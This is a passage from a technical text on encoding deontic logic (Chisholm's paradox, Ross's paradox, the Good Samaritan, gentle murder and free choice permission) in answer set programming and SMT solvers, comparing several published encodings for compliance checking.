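An answer set program consists of rules, and its solver returns *answer sets*, which are sets of statements that satisfy all the rules and contain only what the rules support. Cabalar and Moar introduce the notation in *deolingo* with the example of a light bulb. The rule `light_on :- power_on, not broken.` means that the light is on if the power is on and nothing shows that the bulb is broken. The *choice rule* `{broken} :- hit.` means that if someone has hit the bulb, it may or may not be broken, and the solver returns an answer set for each case. A rule with nothing before the `:-` is a *constraint*, which discards any answer set in which everything after the `:-` holds.

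ASP has two kinds of negation. `not go` means that nothing shows that Jones goes, while `-go` means that he definitely does not go. Both can hold at once, but only the first holds if the program has no information about Jones.

The obvious way to write a duty is as a constraint that discards every answer set in which someone leaves it undone:

```
{go; -go}.            % Jones may go or stay
{tell; -tell}.        % he may tell them or not
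:- not go.            % he ought to go
:- go, not tell.      % if he goes, he ought to tell
:- -go, not -tell.    % if he stays, he ought not to tell
```

This program has one answer set, {go, tell}, in which Jones does everything right. If we add the fact `-go.`, the program has no answer sets, because the third line discards every set without `go`, and no set can contain both `go` and `-go`. The solver then prints "unsatisfiable", and a tool that reports this to the user raises the same false alarm as a translation that drops the "ought".

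### Constraints that switch off

Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, replace the hard constraint with a rule that stops working once someone has broken the duty. Their version of Chisholm's set, with a choice rule added so that the solver can consider both options about telling, is:

```
{tell; -tell}.
-go :- not go, not -go.   % he ought to go
:- go, not tell.          % if he goes, he ought to tell
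:- -go, not -tell.        % if he stays, he ought not to tell
-go.                      % he stays
```

The second line derives `-go` from the absence of `-go`. If nothing else in the program determines whether Jones goes, adding `-go` removes the only reason for adding it. No answer set can satisfy such a rule, so it acts as a constraint and Jones has to go. But if `-go` is derived elsewhere, as in the last line, the condition `not -go` fails and the rule has no effect.

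The program has a single answer set, {-go, -tell}. Jones stays and does not tell, which is the right advice. The same method handles Prakken and Sergot's example of dogs and warning signs without dates. But nothing in the answer set shows that Jones ought to have gone. If we delete the second line, so that he has no duty to go, the answer set stays the same.

Gupta and colleagues describe the violated duty as "dropped" and compare this to what a human would do. That comparison seems wrong, because people do not normally think that breaking a promise means they never owed anything. Gupta and colleagues also count it as an advantage that their method needs no notion of violation, which may be true for planning but not for compliance checking.

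They do offer a variant that records the breach. It replaces `-go` at the start of the second line with a new atom, `ignore_obligation`, and derives that atom from `-go`. The answer set is then `{-go, -tell, ignore_obligation}`. However, Gupta and colleagues write the asparagus exception in the same form as Jones's breach, with the condition `asparagus` lifting the ban on eating with one's fingers. If a translator named that condition the same way, `ignore_obligation` would be true of a guest who did nothing wrong.

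The longest example comes closer to recording a violation. John has borrowed a friend's car and ought to return it, and the atom `fail_to_return_car` switches the duty off. A separate rule derives this atom if the car is wrecked. If John simply keeps the car, no rule derives the atom, so the constraint stays in force and the program again has no answer set. The encoding therefore records a failure only when a rule lists its cause.

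The same thing happens in Chisholm's set if Jones stays at home and telephones anyway. The duty not to tell is still a hard constraint, so adding `tell.` leaves no answer set. A translator who uses this method should write every duty, including the contrary-to-duty obligations, in the form that allows it to be switched off.

### One translation for wide and narrow scope

Gupta and colleagues translate the wide-scope O(p → q) and the narrow-scope p → Oq into the same constraint, `:- p, not q.` They note that we evaluate p in the ideal worlds for wide scope and in the actual world for narrow scope. An answer set describes only one world, so this difference disappears. All four renderings of Chisholm's sentences, including WN and NW, become the same program.

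With this encoding, the translator no longer has to choose a scope, and the contradiction in WN cannot arise. But once Jones stays at home, nothing in the program expresses the ideal duty to go *and tell*, so the encoding does not meet the sixth of Carmo and Jones's requirements.

A more practical problem appears if we leave open whether Jones goes. Gupta and colleagues replace the fact that he stays with `{go; -go}.` and find two acceptable worlds, {go, tell} and {-go, -tell}. In the first he does everything right and in the second he breaks his main duty, but the program does not rank one above the other. Now suppose the telephone is dead, so `-tell` is a fact. The constraint `:- go, not tell.` discards the world where he goes, and the only answer set left is {-go, -tell}. The program therefore rules out going to help his neighbours, who are in a flooded cellar, because he cannot ring them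 first.

A similar loss occurs when a duty appears in the condition of another duty. In one of their examples, people who are *obliged* to wear a hazmat suit must evacuate when the alarm goes off. The translation replaces "obliged to wear" with "wears", which gives `:- hazmat, alarm, not evacuate.` A worker who keeps the suit on in a safe area must then evacuate too, although the original rule did not require it.

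### Penalties for unmet duties

Hatschka and colleagues use *weak constraints*, which add a penalty to an answer set instead of discarding it. The solver returns the answer sets with the lowest total penalty. A weak constraint starts with `:~` and ends with a weight and a level, as in `[1:2]`. The method uses levels to rank duties, since a penalty at a higher level outweighs any number of penalties at lower levels.

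The solver first guesses, for every action, whether it is obligatory (`o`), whether it is forbidden (`f`) and whether the agent does it (`do`). A fixed set of rules, the "common core", then removes inconsistent guesses, and small penalties at level 1 discourage needless duties. The translator adds a weak constraint for each duty, depending on its type:

| Type of duty | Encoding | When the penalty applies |
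|---|---|---|
| Regular | `:~ -o(a). [w:l]` | a is not obligatory |
| Conditional | `:~ -o(a), condition. [w:l]` | The condition holds and a is not obligatory |
| With "or" | `:~ -o(a), -o(b). [w:l]` | Neither a nor b is obligatory |
| With "and" | `:~ not both. [w:l]` and `both :- o(a), o(b).` | a and b are not both obligatory |
| With an exception | `:~ -o(a), not exception. [1:2]` | a is not obligatory and no exception applies |
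| Contrary-to-duty | `:~ -do(a), -o(b). [1:2]` | The agent does not do a, and b is not obligatory |

The contrary-to-duty row encodes a conditional duty that applies whenever the agent leaves *a* undone, whether or not *a* was obligatory. Hatschka and colleagues therefore had to write the seaside exception into both the rule against fences and the rule requiring white paint. The method comes from Hatschka's master's thesis, *Representing Normative Reasoning in Answer Set Programming Using Weak Constraints* (2022), which also applies it to a simplified list of a driver's duties.

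With these encodings, Chisholm's set becomes the following program, to which we add the common core:

```
act(go).  act(tell).
:~ -o(go). [1:2]               % he ought to go
:~ do(go), -o(tell). [1:2]     % if he goes, he ought to tell
:~ -do(go), -f(tell). [1:2]    % if he stays, he ought not to tell
-do(go).                       % he stays
```

The best answer set contains `f(tell)`, which correctly means that telling is forbidden. It also contains `-o(go)`, which means that going is *not obligatory*. This follows from a rule in the common core that an agent does whatever is obligatory. Since Jones does not go, the solver must derive that he had no duty to go, which adds a penalty of 1 at level 2.

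The breach is therefore recorded only as a number, which can also have other causes. In Plato's dilemma, the parent who takes a choking child to hospital incurs the same penalty, 1 at level 2, for missing a lunch appointment that the emergency outweighed. In the fence example, an inland cottage with a fence gets `-f(fence)`, meaning that the fence is not forbidden. Hatschka and colleagues object to treating the white-fence rule as an exception because this partly gives up the original prohibition. Their own answer set also gives it up, although the penalty shows that something has gone wrong.

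The method is better than switching constraints off in other respects. If Jones stays and telephones anyway, the penalty rises to 2 and the program still has an answer set. If he has not decided, the solver selects the world where he goes and tells, because that world has no penalty at level 2.

These properties suit a program that chooses actions, and Hatschka and colleagues tested theirs as a filter on the moves of an agent trained to play Pac-Man. Over 1,000 games with a rule against eating ghosts, the agent ate about one ghost every 32 games. It cannot always obey, because two vulnerable ghosts can corner it. The filter only has to find the least bad move in each position, so treating an impossible duty as no duty does little harm. In a variant where Pac-Man may eat the orange ghost once it has eaten any ghost, the program keeps track of earlier events by copying a special atom into every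 later answer set.

### Duties that must fit the facts

*A logic for default deontic reasoning* reaches a similar result without penalties. Once the manager has failed to review the budget, its logic no longer derives her duty to do so. Each rule has a list of conditions that must hold and a list of statements that must not follow. In contrary-to-duty cases, the second list includes the negation of the facts, which blocks any duty incompatible with them.

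The restriction also blocks the combined duty to review the budget and not submit it. The steps that lead to this duty fail the compatibility check, and the logic accepts only derivations that pass. The logic therefore avoids the pragmatic oddity, which is a problem in many systems that keep the broken duty.

The duty to review the budget still holds "under no factual assumption", so a program can recover it by running the logic twice, once with the facts and once without. A duty has been broken if it appears only in the run without the facts, because the facts contradict it. But this works only for duties without conditions. Suppose the manager reviews the budget and then fails to submit it. The run with all the facts does not derive her duty to submit, because the facts contradict it. The run without facts does not derive it either, because the duty depends on her having reviewed the budget.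 To find this breach, the program has to keep that fact and leave out the fact that she did not submit the budget. It needs a separate run of this kind for each conditional duty.

### Duties that outlast the breach

The system that Cabalar and Moar built, deolingo, extends the ASP solver clingo and keeps a duty and its fulfilment as separate atoms. Nothing forces an obligatory action to happen. Chisholm's set is almost a word-for-word translation:

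```
&obligatory{go}.
&obligatory{tell | go}.       % given that he goes
&obligatory{-tell | -go}.     % given that he stays
-go.
```

The system's definitions produce an answer set containing the fact that Jones stays, the duty to go and the prohibition on telling. A built-in atom, `&violated_obligation{go}`, is true whenever the answer set contains both a duty to go and `-go`, so a program can list broken duties directly. If Jones also telephones, a second atom records the violated prohibition.

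Deolingo's conditional, "given p, ought q", is subtler than the arrow. It yields a duty to do q if p is true, or if p is obligatory and that obligation has not yet been violated. Before anyone knows what Jones will do, the program therefore derives that he ought to go and ought to tell. Once he stays at home, the duty to go no longer supports the duty to tell, and the program derives that he ought not to tell. The conditional thus allows both deontic and factual detachment, but not at the same time, so their conclusions do not conflict.

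The underlying logic, which Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre set out in *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*, also weakens axiom D. An action cannot be both obligatory and forbidden while it is unknown whether the agent does it. Once this is known, both can hold, because the agent has violated one of them. For Ann's two promises about meeting Jones, the program has no answer set before Friday and has one afterwards, with one promise marked as broken. This is reasonable, but adding facts can then hide a real conflict, so a checker should test the commitments alone before it adds what people did.

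The pragmatic oddity remains because, in this logic, two duties imply a duty to do both, so Jones ought to go without telling. A program can reduce the problem by basing its advice only on unviolated duties, which deolingo marks with another built-in atom, and listing the violated ones separately.

*Defeasible deontic logic*, which Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo developed, handles contrary-to-duty obligations with a chain. *Defeasible* rules are rules that a stronger rule can override. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, explain the notation: b₁ ⊗ b₂ means that b₁ is obligatory and that, if the facts show that b₁ did not happen, b₂ becomes obligatory. Chisholm's duties need two rules, where ⇒ₒ introduces a duty:

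- r₁: ⇒ₒ go ⊗ ¬tell (he ought to go, and failing that, he ought not to tell)
- r₂: go ⇒ₒ tell (if he goes, he ought to tell)

Given ¬go, the logic derives both the duty to go and the duty not to tell. In Governatori and Rotolo's system, the second duty in a chain is derivable only if the first is, so the broken duty must stay among the conclusions. A program can find the breach by comparing that duty with the facts.

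The chain also handles exceptions. We can write the first two fence rules as one chain, ¬fence ⊗ white fence, and add a stronger rule that permits fences by the sea. For a seaside cottage, the stronger rule defeats the ban, so the duty to make the fence white never arises. The translator therefore has to write the exception only once.

There are two objections to using a chain for every contrary-to-duty obligation. First, a chain merges two of the original sentences into a single rule, so the form of one depends on the other, which violates Carmo and Jones's ninth requirement. Second, a chain implies that fulfilling the second duty compensates for breaking the first. Waldner and colleagues call ⊗ a "compensatory" operator and value the logic because an agent can violate an initial duty and still remain within the law. That reading suits a fine for an overdue book, but not the Jones of Chisholm's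 paradox, whose silence does not make up for failing to help his neighbors, or the owner of an inland fence, who still owes the fine after painting the fence white.

Waldner and colleagues used the logic to control a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. One rule is that the cube must not be in the centre cell and, if it is there, must leave. In 400 runs, an arm that treated the rules as binding kept the cube out of forbidden cells 64.7% of the time, 5.9 times as often as one that ignored them. Most of the remaining failures came from errors in locating the cube, since adding a safety margin for them raised the figure to 88.7%.

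Their rules also require a record of the past. Once the cube has left the centre, the duty not to be there is fulfilled again, and the logic no longer derives a breach. But another rule turns a signal red if the cube has passed through the centre, so the researchers record the visit as a separate fact, `visited(4)`, where 4 is the number of the centre cell. Any system that tests one moment at a time needs a similar record if it has to report violations after they end.

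This logic does not need a special solver because it can be written in answer set programming (ASP). *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic* (Governatori, 2024) encodes the whole logic this way, and the robot experiment also used an ASP version.

### A breach variable for each duty

An ordinary satisfiability solver has no choice rules, weak constraints or chains, but it can do most of this with one extra variable per duty. Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "he tells them", as before, and let b₁, b₂ and b₃ mean that he breaks the first, second or third duty. In the input language that Z3 and other SMT solvers accept, Chisholm's set is:

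```
(declare-const g Bool) (declare-const t Bool)
(declare-const b1 Bool)
(declare-const b2 Bool)
(declare-const b3 Bool)
(assert (= b1 (not g)))          ; he ought to go
(assert (= b2 (and g (not t))))  ; if he goes, ought to tell
(assert (= b3 (and (not g) t)))  ; if he stays, ought not to
```

The equals signs matter because if we only wrote "he goes or b₁ is true", the solver could set b₁ to true even when Jones goes, and report a breach that never happened.

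These formulas are satisfiable whatever Jones does, because they define what would count as a breach without ruling it out. The checker then runs three kinds of query.

1. *Which duties has he broken?* For each duty, add the facts and the assumption that its breach variable is false. If the result is unsatisfiable, the facts prove the breach.
2. *Do the duties conflict?* For each condition on the list, set aside the duties that the condition itself breaks. Then test whether the condition is satisfiable with the breach variables of all the other duties set to false.
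3. *What should he do?* Add the opposite of a proposed action to the second test. If the result is unsatisfiable, meeting the remaining duties requires the action.

For Chisholm's set, the results are:

| Condition | Duties it breaks | Can he meet the others? | What this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Yes | Going and telling |
| He goes (g) | None | Yes | Telling |
| He stays (¬g) | The duty to go | Yes | Not telling |

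The last row comes from the command `(check-sat-assuming ((not g) (not b2) (not b3)))`, which returns "sat". If we also assumed `(not b1)`, the solver would return "unsat", because the duty would again be a hard constraint. Allowing the duty to be broken removes the false alarm, and b₁ still records the breach.

Each condition needs its own test because a single overall test misses conflicts among contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose someone adds a fourth duty, that Jones ought to tell his neighbours if he stays at home. This contradicts the third duty, but with no condition the solver still returns "sat", because Jones can meet all four duties by going and telling. Under ¬g it returns "unsat", and the unsat core contains only the third and fourth duties, which are the ones to reconsider.

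The method also handles the dead telephone better than a constraint that switches off. Given ¬t, Jones can meet the first duty by going or the second by staying, but not both, so the solver correctly returns "unsat". The checker can then compare the importance of the two duties, whereas the program with the switch had him stay home.

Breach variables resemble a 1950s proposal by Alan Ross Anderson, who defined "it ought to be that p" as "necessarily, if not p, then the sanction follows", with one constant for the sanction. Gupta and colleagues repeat a standard objection that some duties, such as being kind to strangers, have no sanction. Breach variables avoid this objection because they record only that someone has not done what a duty requires. Since each duty has its own variable, the program can also identify which duty someone broke, which is impossible with a single constant.

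The translator still has to sort the sentences first. An exception belongs in the definition of the breach, so eating with one's fingers breaks the rule only if the host has not served asparagus. Without the exception, the test for the condition "the host serves asparagus" would report a conflict that is not in the code of etiquette. The exception for a fence by the sea has to appear in two definitions, as it does with weak constraints. Permissions get no variable of their own, because nobody can break a permission. They appear only as exceptions to duties, so this encoding cannot check whether a code both permits and forbids the same act.

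The number of tests can also grow quickly. If there ought to be a warning sign when there is a dog, and no signs during a storm, the duties conflict only when there is both a dog and a storm. The checker therefore has to test combinations of conditions, and each new condition can double their number. For a long list of duties, it is faster to look for pairs that require opposite things and test only the situations in which both apply, although this will miss conflicts that arise only among three or more duties.

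## When a duty entails too much: Ross's letter, the Good Samaritan and the gentle murderer

The repairs so far concern duties with an "if" part. The inheritance rule, by which Op entails Oq whenever p logically entails q, also causes problems for duties without one. Alf Ross published the best-known example in 1941. Let m stand for "you mail the letter" and b for "you burn it".

1. Om, because you ought to mail the letter.
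2. m entails m ∨ b, since an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is.
3. The inheritance rule gives O(m ∨ b), so you ought to mail the letter or burn it.

Ross was arguing against logicians who wanted to draw inferences between commands. Commands are neither true nor false, so Walter Dubislav and Jørgen Jørgensen had proposed working with the sentences that describe what happens when someone obeys them. On their proposal, one command entails another if the sentence describing obedience to the first entails the sentence describing obedience to the second. Hansen recounts how Ross used this method to derive "Post the letter or burn it!" from "Post the letter!" Anyone who accepts this inference, as R. M. Hare did, must accept that burning the letter satisfies the derived command, though not the original one.

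### What the duty to mail or burn does

A consistent list of duties remains consistent under Ross's inference. Even if we add a ban on burning, O¬b, the formulas Om, O(m ∨ b) and O¬b are jointly satisfiable, because you can mail the letter and not burn it in every ideal world. For the same reason, O(m ∨ b) does not entail Pb, a permission to burn the letter, although English speakers tend to hear that permission in "you ought to mail the letter or burn it" (the free choice problem).

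SDL also does not imply that someone who has failed to mail the letter ought to burn it. In *Alf Ross' paradox*, Persson sets out Sven Danielsson's two starting principles: a version of the inheritance rule for actions, and the rule that if you ought to do a or b, and you do not do a, then you ought to do b. Together they produce a duty to burn an unmailed letter, but SDL contains only the inheritance rule. Since m ∨ b is equivalent to ¬m → b, O(m ∨ b) is a conditional duty with wide scope, which does not permit factual detachment. Persson says the paradox put him off deontic logic, because natural language can express the matter easily enough without one.

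Lindström (2007) likewise distinguishes the duty to mail or burn the letter from a stronger paradox, in which you may burn it once it is too late to mail it. The stronger version needs a further principle, that if you ought to do a or b and a becomes impossible, you may do b. This principle is reasonable if someone has asked you to bring dessert or a salad and the shop has run out of dessert, but not if a program added the "or b" to a duty to do a.

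The harm comes from how a program uses the derived duty. If it lists the logical consequences of a duty for a user, it may print "you must mail the letter or burn it", which sounds like a choice. If it checks compliance, it may count the derived duty as fulfilled when you burn the letter. It would then report one duty broken and one fulfilled, although you had only one duty and broke it.

*A semantics for obligations* (2008) makes the problem clearer with two unrelated duties, to post a letter and to water the plants. The inheritance rule yields a duty to post the letter or *not* water the plants. Someone who neither posts the letter nor waters the plants breaks both original duties but fulfils the derived one. The paper attributes the problem to the unrestricted weakening of duties. The word "or" does not cause it, because it is reasonable to require a witness to an accident to call an ambulance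 or give first aid.

A compliance check should therefore count only the duties on the original list. Derived duties are still useful for finding breaches. If m ∨ b is false, so is m, and in general a broken derived duty means that at least one of the duties it came from has also been broken. But fulfilling a derived duty does not show compliance, because even the worst behaviour satisfies infinitely many derived commands, as Hansen notes.

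Ross's inference causes more serious problems when duties conflict, as when Ann has promised one person that she will mail a letter and another that she won't. Bas van Fraassen suggested tolerating such conflicts by combining two duties only if it is possible to fulfil both.

1. Om gives O(m ∨ b), by the inheritance rule.
2. The other promise gives O¬m.
3. Ann can fulfil both of these duties by burning the letter, so they combine into O((m ∨ b) ∧ ¬m), which is equivalent to O(b ∧ ¬m).
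4. The inheritance rule gives Ob.

So Ann ought to burn the letter, and the same steps make any other act obligatory, which is deontic explosion again. *Detachment in Normative Systems* (Parent and van der Torre 2017) compares this with a sensible inference that uses the same two rules. "Honour your father or your mother" and "do not honour your mother" should together imply "honour your father". Unlike in Ann's case, someone issued the command with "or" in it.

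### A duty that somebody be robbed

Arthur Prior described the *Good Samaritan paradox* in 1958. In his example, Jones ought to help Smith, whom a thief has robbed. Let h stand for "Jones helps Smith" and r for "a thief has robbed Smith".

1. O(h ∧ r), because Jones ought to help the robbed man.
2. h ∧ r entails r.
3. The inheritance rule gives Or, so it ought to be that a thief has robbed Smith.

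This conclusion is worse than the duty to mail or burn, because nobody would accept it on any reading. If the list includes a ban on robbery, O¬r, then axiom D makes the set unsatisfiable, and the checker wrongly reports that a code cannot both forbid robbery and require people to help its victims. Since ¬r entails ¬(h ∧ r), the same rule also turns a ban on robbing Smith into a ban on his being robbed and helped.

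A duty to know something has the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jane, a doctor, who ought to know that there is no cure for an illness. People can only know what is true, so the inheritance rule implies that there ought to be no cure.

The robbery should be formalized as the condition of the duty, not as part of its content. This gives O(h|r), "given that a thief has robbed Smith, Jones ought to help him". Suppose the best worlds have no robbery, the next best have a robbery followed by help, and the worst have a robbery and no help. Then O¬r and O(h|r) are both true. Even if h means "Jones helps the victim of the robbery", which entails r, the inheritance rule gives only O(r|r), an instance of the harmless axiom O(p|p).

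The narrow-scope formula, r → Oh, is less reliable. It works if h means "Jones gives Smith first aid", because giving first aid does not entail a robbery. But if h entails r, we can derive Oh from r, and then Or from Oh, as before.

Gupta and colleagues offer two ASP encodings of the Good Samaritan and conclude that it is arguably not a paradox. One encoding, `:- rob, not help.`, puts the robbery in the condition and works well. The other splits O(h ∧ r) into two constraints. Gupta and colleagues translate a duty to do p as `:- not p.`, so one of these constraints would discard every answer set without a robbery, which would preserve the absurd duty that the robbery occur.

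### A duty to kill gently

James Forrester's *gentle murder paradox*, from 1984, turns the same rule into a contradiction. In Robinson (2010), in *Reply to “Forrester's Paradox”*, the ingredients are two apparently innocuous rules, SDL, a principle about adverbs and a fact. The rules are that Smith must not murder Jones, and that if he does, he must do it gently. The principle is that a gentle murder is a murder. With k for "Smith kills Jones" and g for "Smith kills Jones gently", the derivation is:

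1. O¬k, because Smith ought not to kill Jones.
2. k → Og, because if he kills him, he ought to do it gently.
3. k, because he kills him.
4. Lines 2 and 3 give Og.
5. g entails k, so the inheritance rule gives Ok.
6. By axiom D, Ok implies ¬O¬k, which contradicts line 1.

The white fence around an inland cottage led to a contradiction in the same way. Adding dates doesn't help here either, just as it didn't with the dogs and warning signs, because the killing and the gentle killing are the same event. The case also counts against treating the ban on killing as merely an "ideal" duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the mere fact that someone is going to do something horrible and avoidable would then make a slightly less horrible act obligatory.

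Robinson words the second rule as "It is obligatory that, if Smith murders Jones, then Smith murders Jones gently", which suggests wide scope, O(k → g). This reading avoids the contradiction, but the formula then follows from the primary duty not to murder and no longer expresses a preference for gentleness. Chisholm's third sentence has the same problem when read with wide scope.

The two-place operator preserves the preference for a gentle killing over a brutal one. Suppose the best worlds have no killing, the next best have a gentle one, and the worst have a brutal one. Then O¬k and O(g|k) are both true. The inheritance rule still applies to the content of the conditional duty, but it yields only O(k|k). The contradiction disappears because Og cannot be inferred from O(g|k) and k.

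A two-place operator is not enough if the logic also lets conditions be strengthened freely, as van der Torre and Tan, in *Contextual Deontic Logic*, show:

1. O¬k, because Smith ought not to kill Jones.
2. ¬k entails ¬g, so the inheritance rule gives O¬g.
3. Strengthening the condition gives O(¬g|k).
4. This contradicts O(g|k).

Line 2 is correct, since a ban on killing covers gentle killing. The mistake is in line 3, which does not follow in a logic of ranked worlds, just as the similar step failed for Jones's duty to feed his cat. Weakening followed by strengthening would also turn the duty to mail the letter into a duty to burn it if you do not mail it. In Carmo and Jones's logic, a similar pair of steps gave Jones a duty to burn down the barn.

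Parent and van der Torre point out that the axiom O(p|p) prevents a logic from recording a violation as O(¬k|k), "given that Smith kills, he ought not to". A program that queries only what ought to be the case given the killing will therefore report the duty to be gentle but leave out the ban on killing, O¬k, which it has to look up separately. Rossi and Sprenger (2025) address the problem of "if A then ought A", along with Chisholm's paradox and the miners puzzle, using a one-place O and a conditional with three truth values.

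Gupta and colleagues write the second rule as a hard constraint in ASP, so the false alarm occurs again if Smith kills brutally, as it did when Jones stayed at home and telephoned anyway.

### Keeping the rule

Many logicians think Ross's inference needs no repair. Hansen reports that Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen found it no more paradoxical than the inference from p to p ∨ q. He also reports that von Wright, who once called it "odd", later called it "not in the least paradoxical". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hector-Neri Castañeda's explanation is that nobody who knew John ought to mail the letter would say merely that he ought to mail it or burn it. Similarly, if you know Ann is in Paris, it is true but misleading to say she is in Paris or Rome.

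This defence keeps every wanted inference, including the one from "ought to do a and b" to "ought to do a". It seems right about Ross's letter. But a program that lists consequences will output the statement that nobody would make, so its designer still has to prevent that. The defence also does not help with the robbed man, because "it ought to be that a thief has robbed Smith" is false, not just uninformative.

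Gupta and colleagues dismiss Ross's paradox for a different reason. They treat the "or" as a claim that people mail letters by posting or burning them, and object that burning is not a way of mailing. Ross's inference does not depend on this claim, since m entails m ∨ b for any b. Their rules, `post :- mail.` and `burn :- mail.`, also imply that anyone who mails the letter both posts and burns it, which turns the "or" into an "and".

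### Restricting or dropping the rule

Danielsson's restriction allows Op to be derived from O(p ∧ q) only if q could be either true or false while p is false. This blocks Ross's derivation as it blocked Prior's, but Hansen's reply applies here too. If you ought to write the letter (w) as well as mail it, your two duties combine into O(m ∧ w), which is equivalent to O((m ∨ b) ∧ ((m ∨ ¬b) ∧ w)). When you neither mail nor burn the letter, the second conjunct, (m ∨ ¬b) ∧ w, is true if you write it and false if you do not, so the restriction allows O(m ∨ b) to be derived.

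Also requiring that q could be either true or false while p is *true* does not help. You could write and mail the letter, or burn it without mailing it, so the example meets this stricter condition too.

The restriction also blocks inferences that people need while permitting one that Ota Weinberger rejected, which makes it a poor trade-off for a checker. A traveller who may bring a carton of cigarettes and three quarts of liquor into the United States can no longer conclude that she may bring the liquor. A general ban on stealing no longer implies that readers of Proust must not steal. Yet if you ought to leave the window closed and play the piano, it still follows that you ought to play the piano, the inference Weinberger rejected, even though playing with the window open may be forbidden.

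Other logics drop the inheritance rule. In *neighbourhood semantics*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, each world has a list of obligatory propositions, and Op is true there if p is on the list. Weaker propositions that follow from p are not added automatically. This blocks Ross's inference, the derivation of a duty that a thief rob Smith, and the step from "kill gently" to "kill". It also blocks the argument about honouring one's father and the inference from "you ought to close the door and turn on the light" to "you ought to close the door". Hansen calls a logic without any such inference "much too weak".

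A checker without the inheritance rule can also miss conflicts. Suppose a company requires employees to report an error and apologise, but also forbids them to apologise. In SDL, the requirement implies a duty to apologise, which contradicts the ban. Without the inheritance rule, axiom D does not apply, because "do not apologise" is not the negation of "report and apologise". The checker could instead test whether both duties can be fulfilled together. But this test would also reject Smith's duties not to kill and to kill gently, so the false alarm would return if the program derives the duty to kill gently from the fact that Smith kills.

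Hansen's argument against Danielsson replaces m with an equivalent formula. Kit Fine's *truthmaker semantics* can block such replacements, because it interprets a command by the actions that exactly comply with it. Two formulas can then be true in the same worlds and still state different duties. But an ordinary solver treats equivalent formulas as interchangeable, so a program would need an extra mechanism to distinguish them.

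Hatschka and colleagues avoid Ross's inference more simply, by applying "obligatory" only to single actions. Their program has two best answer sets. Both contain the duty to mail the letter and no duty to burn it, but in one the agent burns it anyway. Adding a rule that nobody can both mail and burn the letter removes that answer set.

### Keeping facts out of the duty

Moving the robbery into the condition solves the Good Samaritan paradox without changing the inheritance rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Castañeda and James Tomberlin argued that the paradox is a puzzle about conditional obligation. It is hard for a translator to know which parts of a sentence to move into the condition, because "help Smith, whom a thief has robbed" and "write the letter and mail it" can both be translated as conjunctions.

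To decide whether part of a description belongs inside the duty or is a condition on it, one can ask whether the agent would break the duty if that part were false. If nobody has robbed Smith, Jones does nothing wrong by not helping him, so the robbery is a condition. If you never write the letter, you have broken your duty to write and mail it, so writing belongs inside the duty. Making it a condition would give O(m|w), which does not require you to write anything, so "ought to write" would no longer follow from "ought to write and mail".

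Even after a correct move, the program has to include the robbery in the condition when it queries for advice, just as it has to include Jones's staying at home. The method also does not help with Ross's letter, which involves no background fact, or remove the killing from "kill gently", where the two-place operator makes its presence harmless instead.

### Filtering the report

A program can also reason with the inheritance rule but hide some of the results. Van der Torre and Tan distinguish *explicit* duties, which someone has laid down, from *implicit* ones, which follow from them. They compare this to knowing the laws of mathematics without explicitly knowing every theorem. In their system, each derived duty has a label recording the contents of the duties it came from, and a derivation stops if the label contradicts the condition. The duty not to kill gently, for example, comes from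 the duty not to kill, so its label is ¬k and it cannot acquire the condition k.

The labels would also be useful in reports. "You ought to play the piano" is much less misleading if the program adds that this follows from a duty to leave the window closed and play the piano.

To hide redundant duties, the program can split each "and" into separate duties and then test each derived duty that contains an "or". It deletes one part at a time and uses the solver to check whether the shorter duty still follows. If it does, the program hides the longer one. Hiding every duty that is weaker than one on the list would not work, because it would hide "close the door" whenever the list contains "close the door and turn on the light".

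| Original duties | Derived duty | Shorter duty that follows | Printed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail the letter | Mail it or burn it | Mail it | No |
| Post the letter; water the plants | Post the letter or do not water the plants | Post the letter | No |
| Call an ambulance or give first aid | The same | None | Yes |
| Close the door and turn on the light | Close the door | None | Yes |
| Honour your father or mother; do not honour your mother | Honour your father | None | Yes |
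| O(h ∧ r), for the robbed man | It ought to be that a thief has robbed Smith | None | Yes |

The last row shows why the filter cannot replace a careful translation. The filter also has no effect on contradictions, so Forrester's case still needs the two-place operator.

Such a filter leaves the logic unchanged, but it can hide a consequence that a user needs. If a traveller ought to bring her passport, it follows that she ought to bring a passport or an identity card, and a clerk may only need to know that she must bring one or the other. The program should therefore filter the list it prints unprompted but still answer direct questions. If the clerk asks whether she must bring one of the two, it can answer yes and add that the document has to be a passport.

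## Permission with "or": the free choice problem

A host who says "you may have tea or coffee" normally lets the guest choose either one. Georg Henrik von Wright noticed the same thing about "you may work or relax". The step from "you may do a or b" to "you may do a and you may do b" is called the *free choice inference*. SDL does not allow it, and in 1973 Hans Kamp showed why logicians cannot simply add it. Because SDL conflicts with ordinary judgement here, *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) uses the inference to test language models.

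### A ban that the solver overlooks

Let t stand for "the guest has tea" and c for "the guest has coffee". In SDL, P(t ∨ c) is true if she has tea or coffee in at least one ideal world. If she has tea and no coffee in every ideal world, then P(t ∨ c) is true but Pc is false.

If a house rule also forbids coffee (O¬c), the two formulas are satisfiable together, so the checker reports that the host's commitments are consistent, though most people would say the host has offered something the rules forbid. Aloni (2022) observes in *Logic and conversation* that someone who has said "You may go to Paris or Rome" cannot comfortably add "in fact you may not go to Paris".

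The solver also derives Pt, since some ideal world has tea or coffee and none has coffee. The offer now covers only tea, but the checker gives no warning, because it would report an inconsistency only if the rules banned tea as well. Similarly, a staff handbook could let employees travel by train or by air in one chapter, ban air travel in another, and still pass the consistency check.

### Why adding the inference as an axiom is worse

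The obvious remedy is a new axiom, P(a ∨ b) → (Pa ∧ Pb). But permissions in SDL obey their own version of the inheritance rule: if a entails q, then Pa entails Pq, because an ideal world where a is true is also one where q is true. Together, the two principles permit everything:

1. Pa, because the guest may have tea.
2. P(a ∨ b), by inheritance, where b can be any statement.
3. Pb, by the new axiom.

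So a guest who may have tea may also burn down the kitchen. If the list contains a duty, the result is a contradiction:

1. Oa, because the guest ought to pay for her drink.
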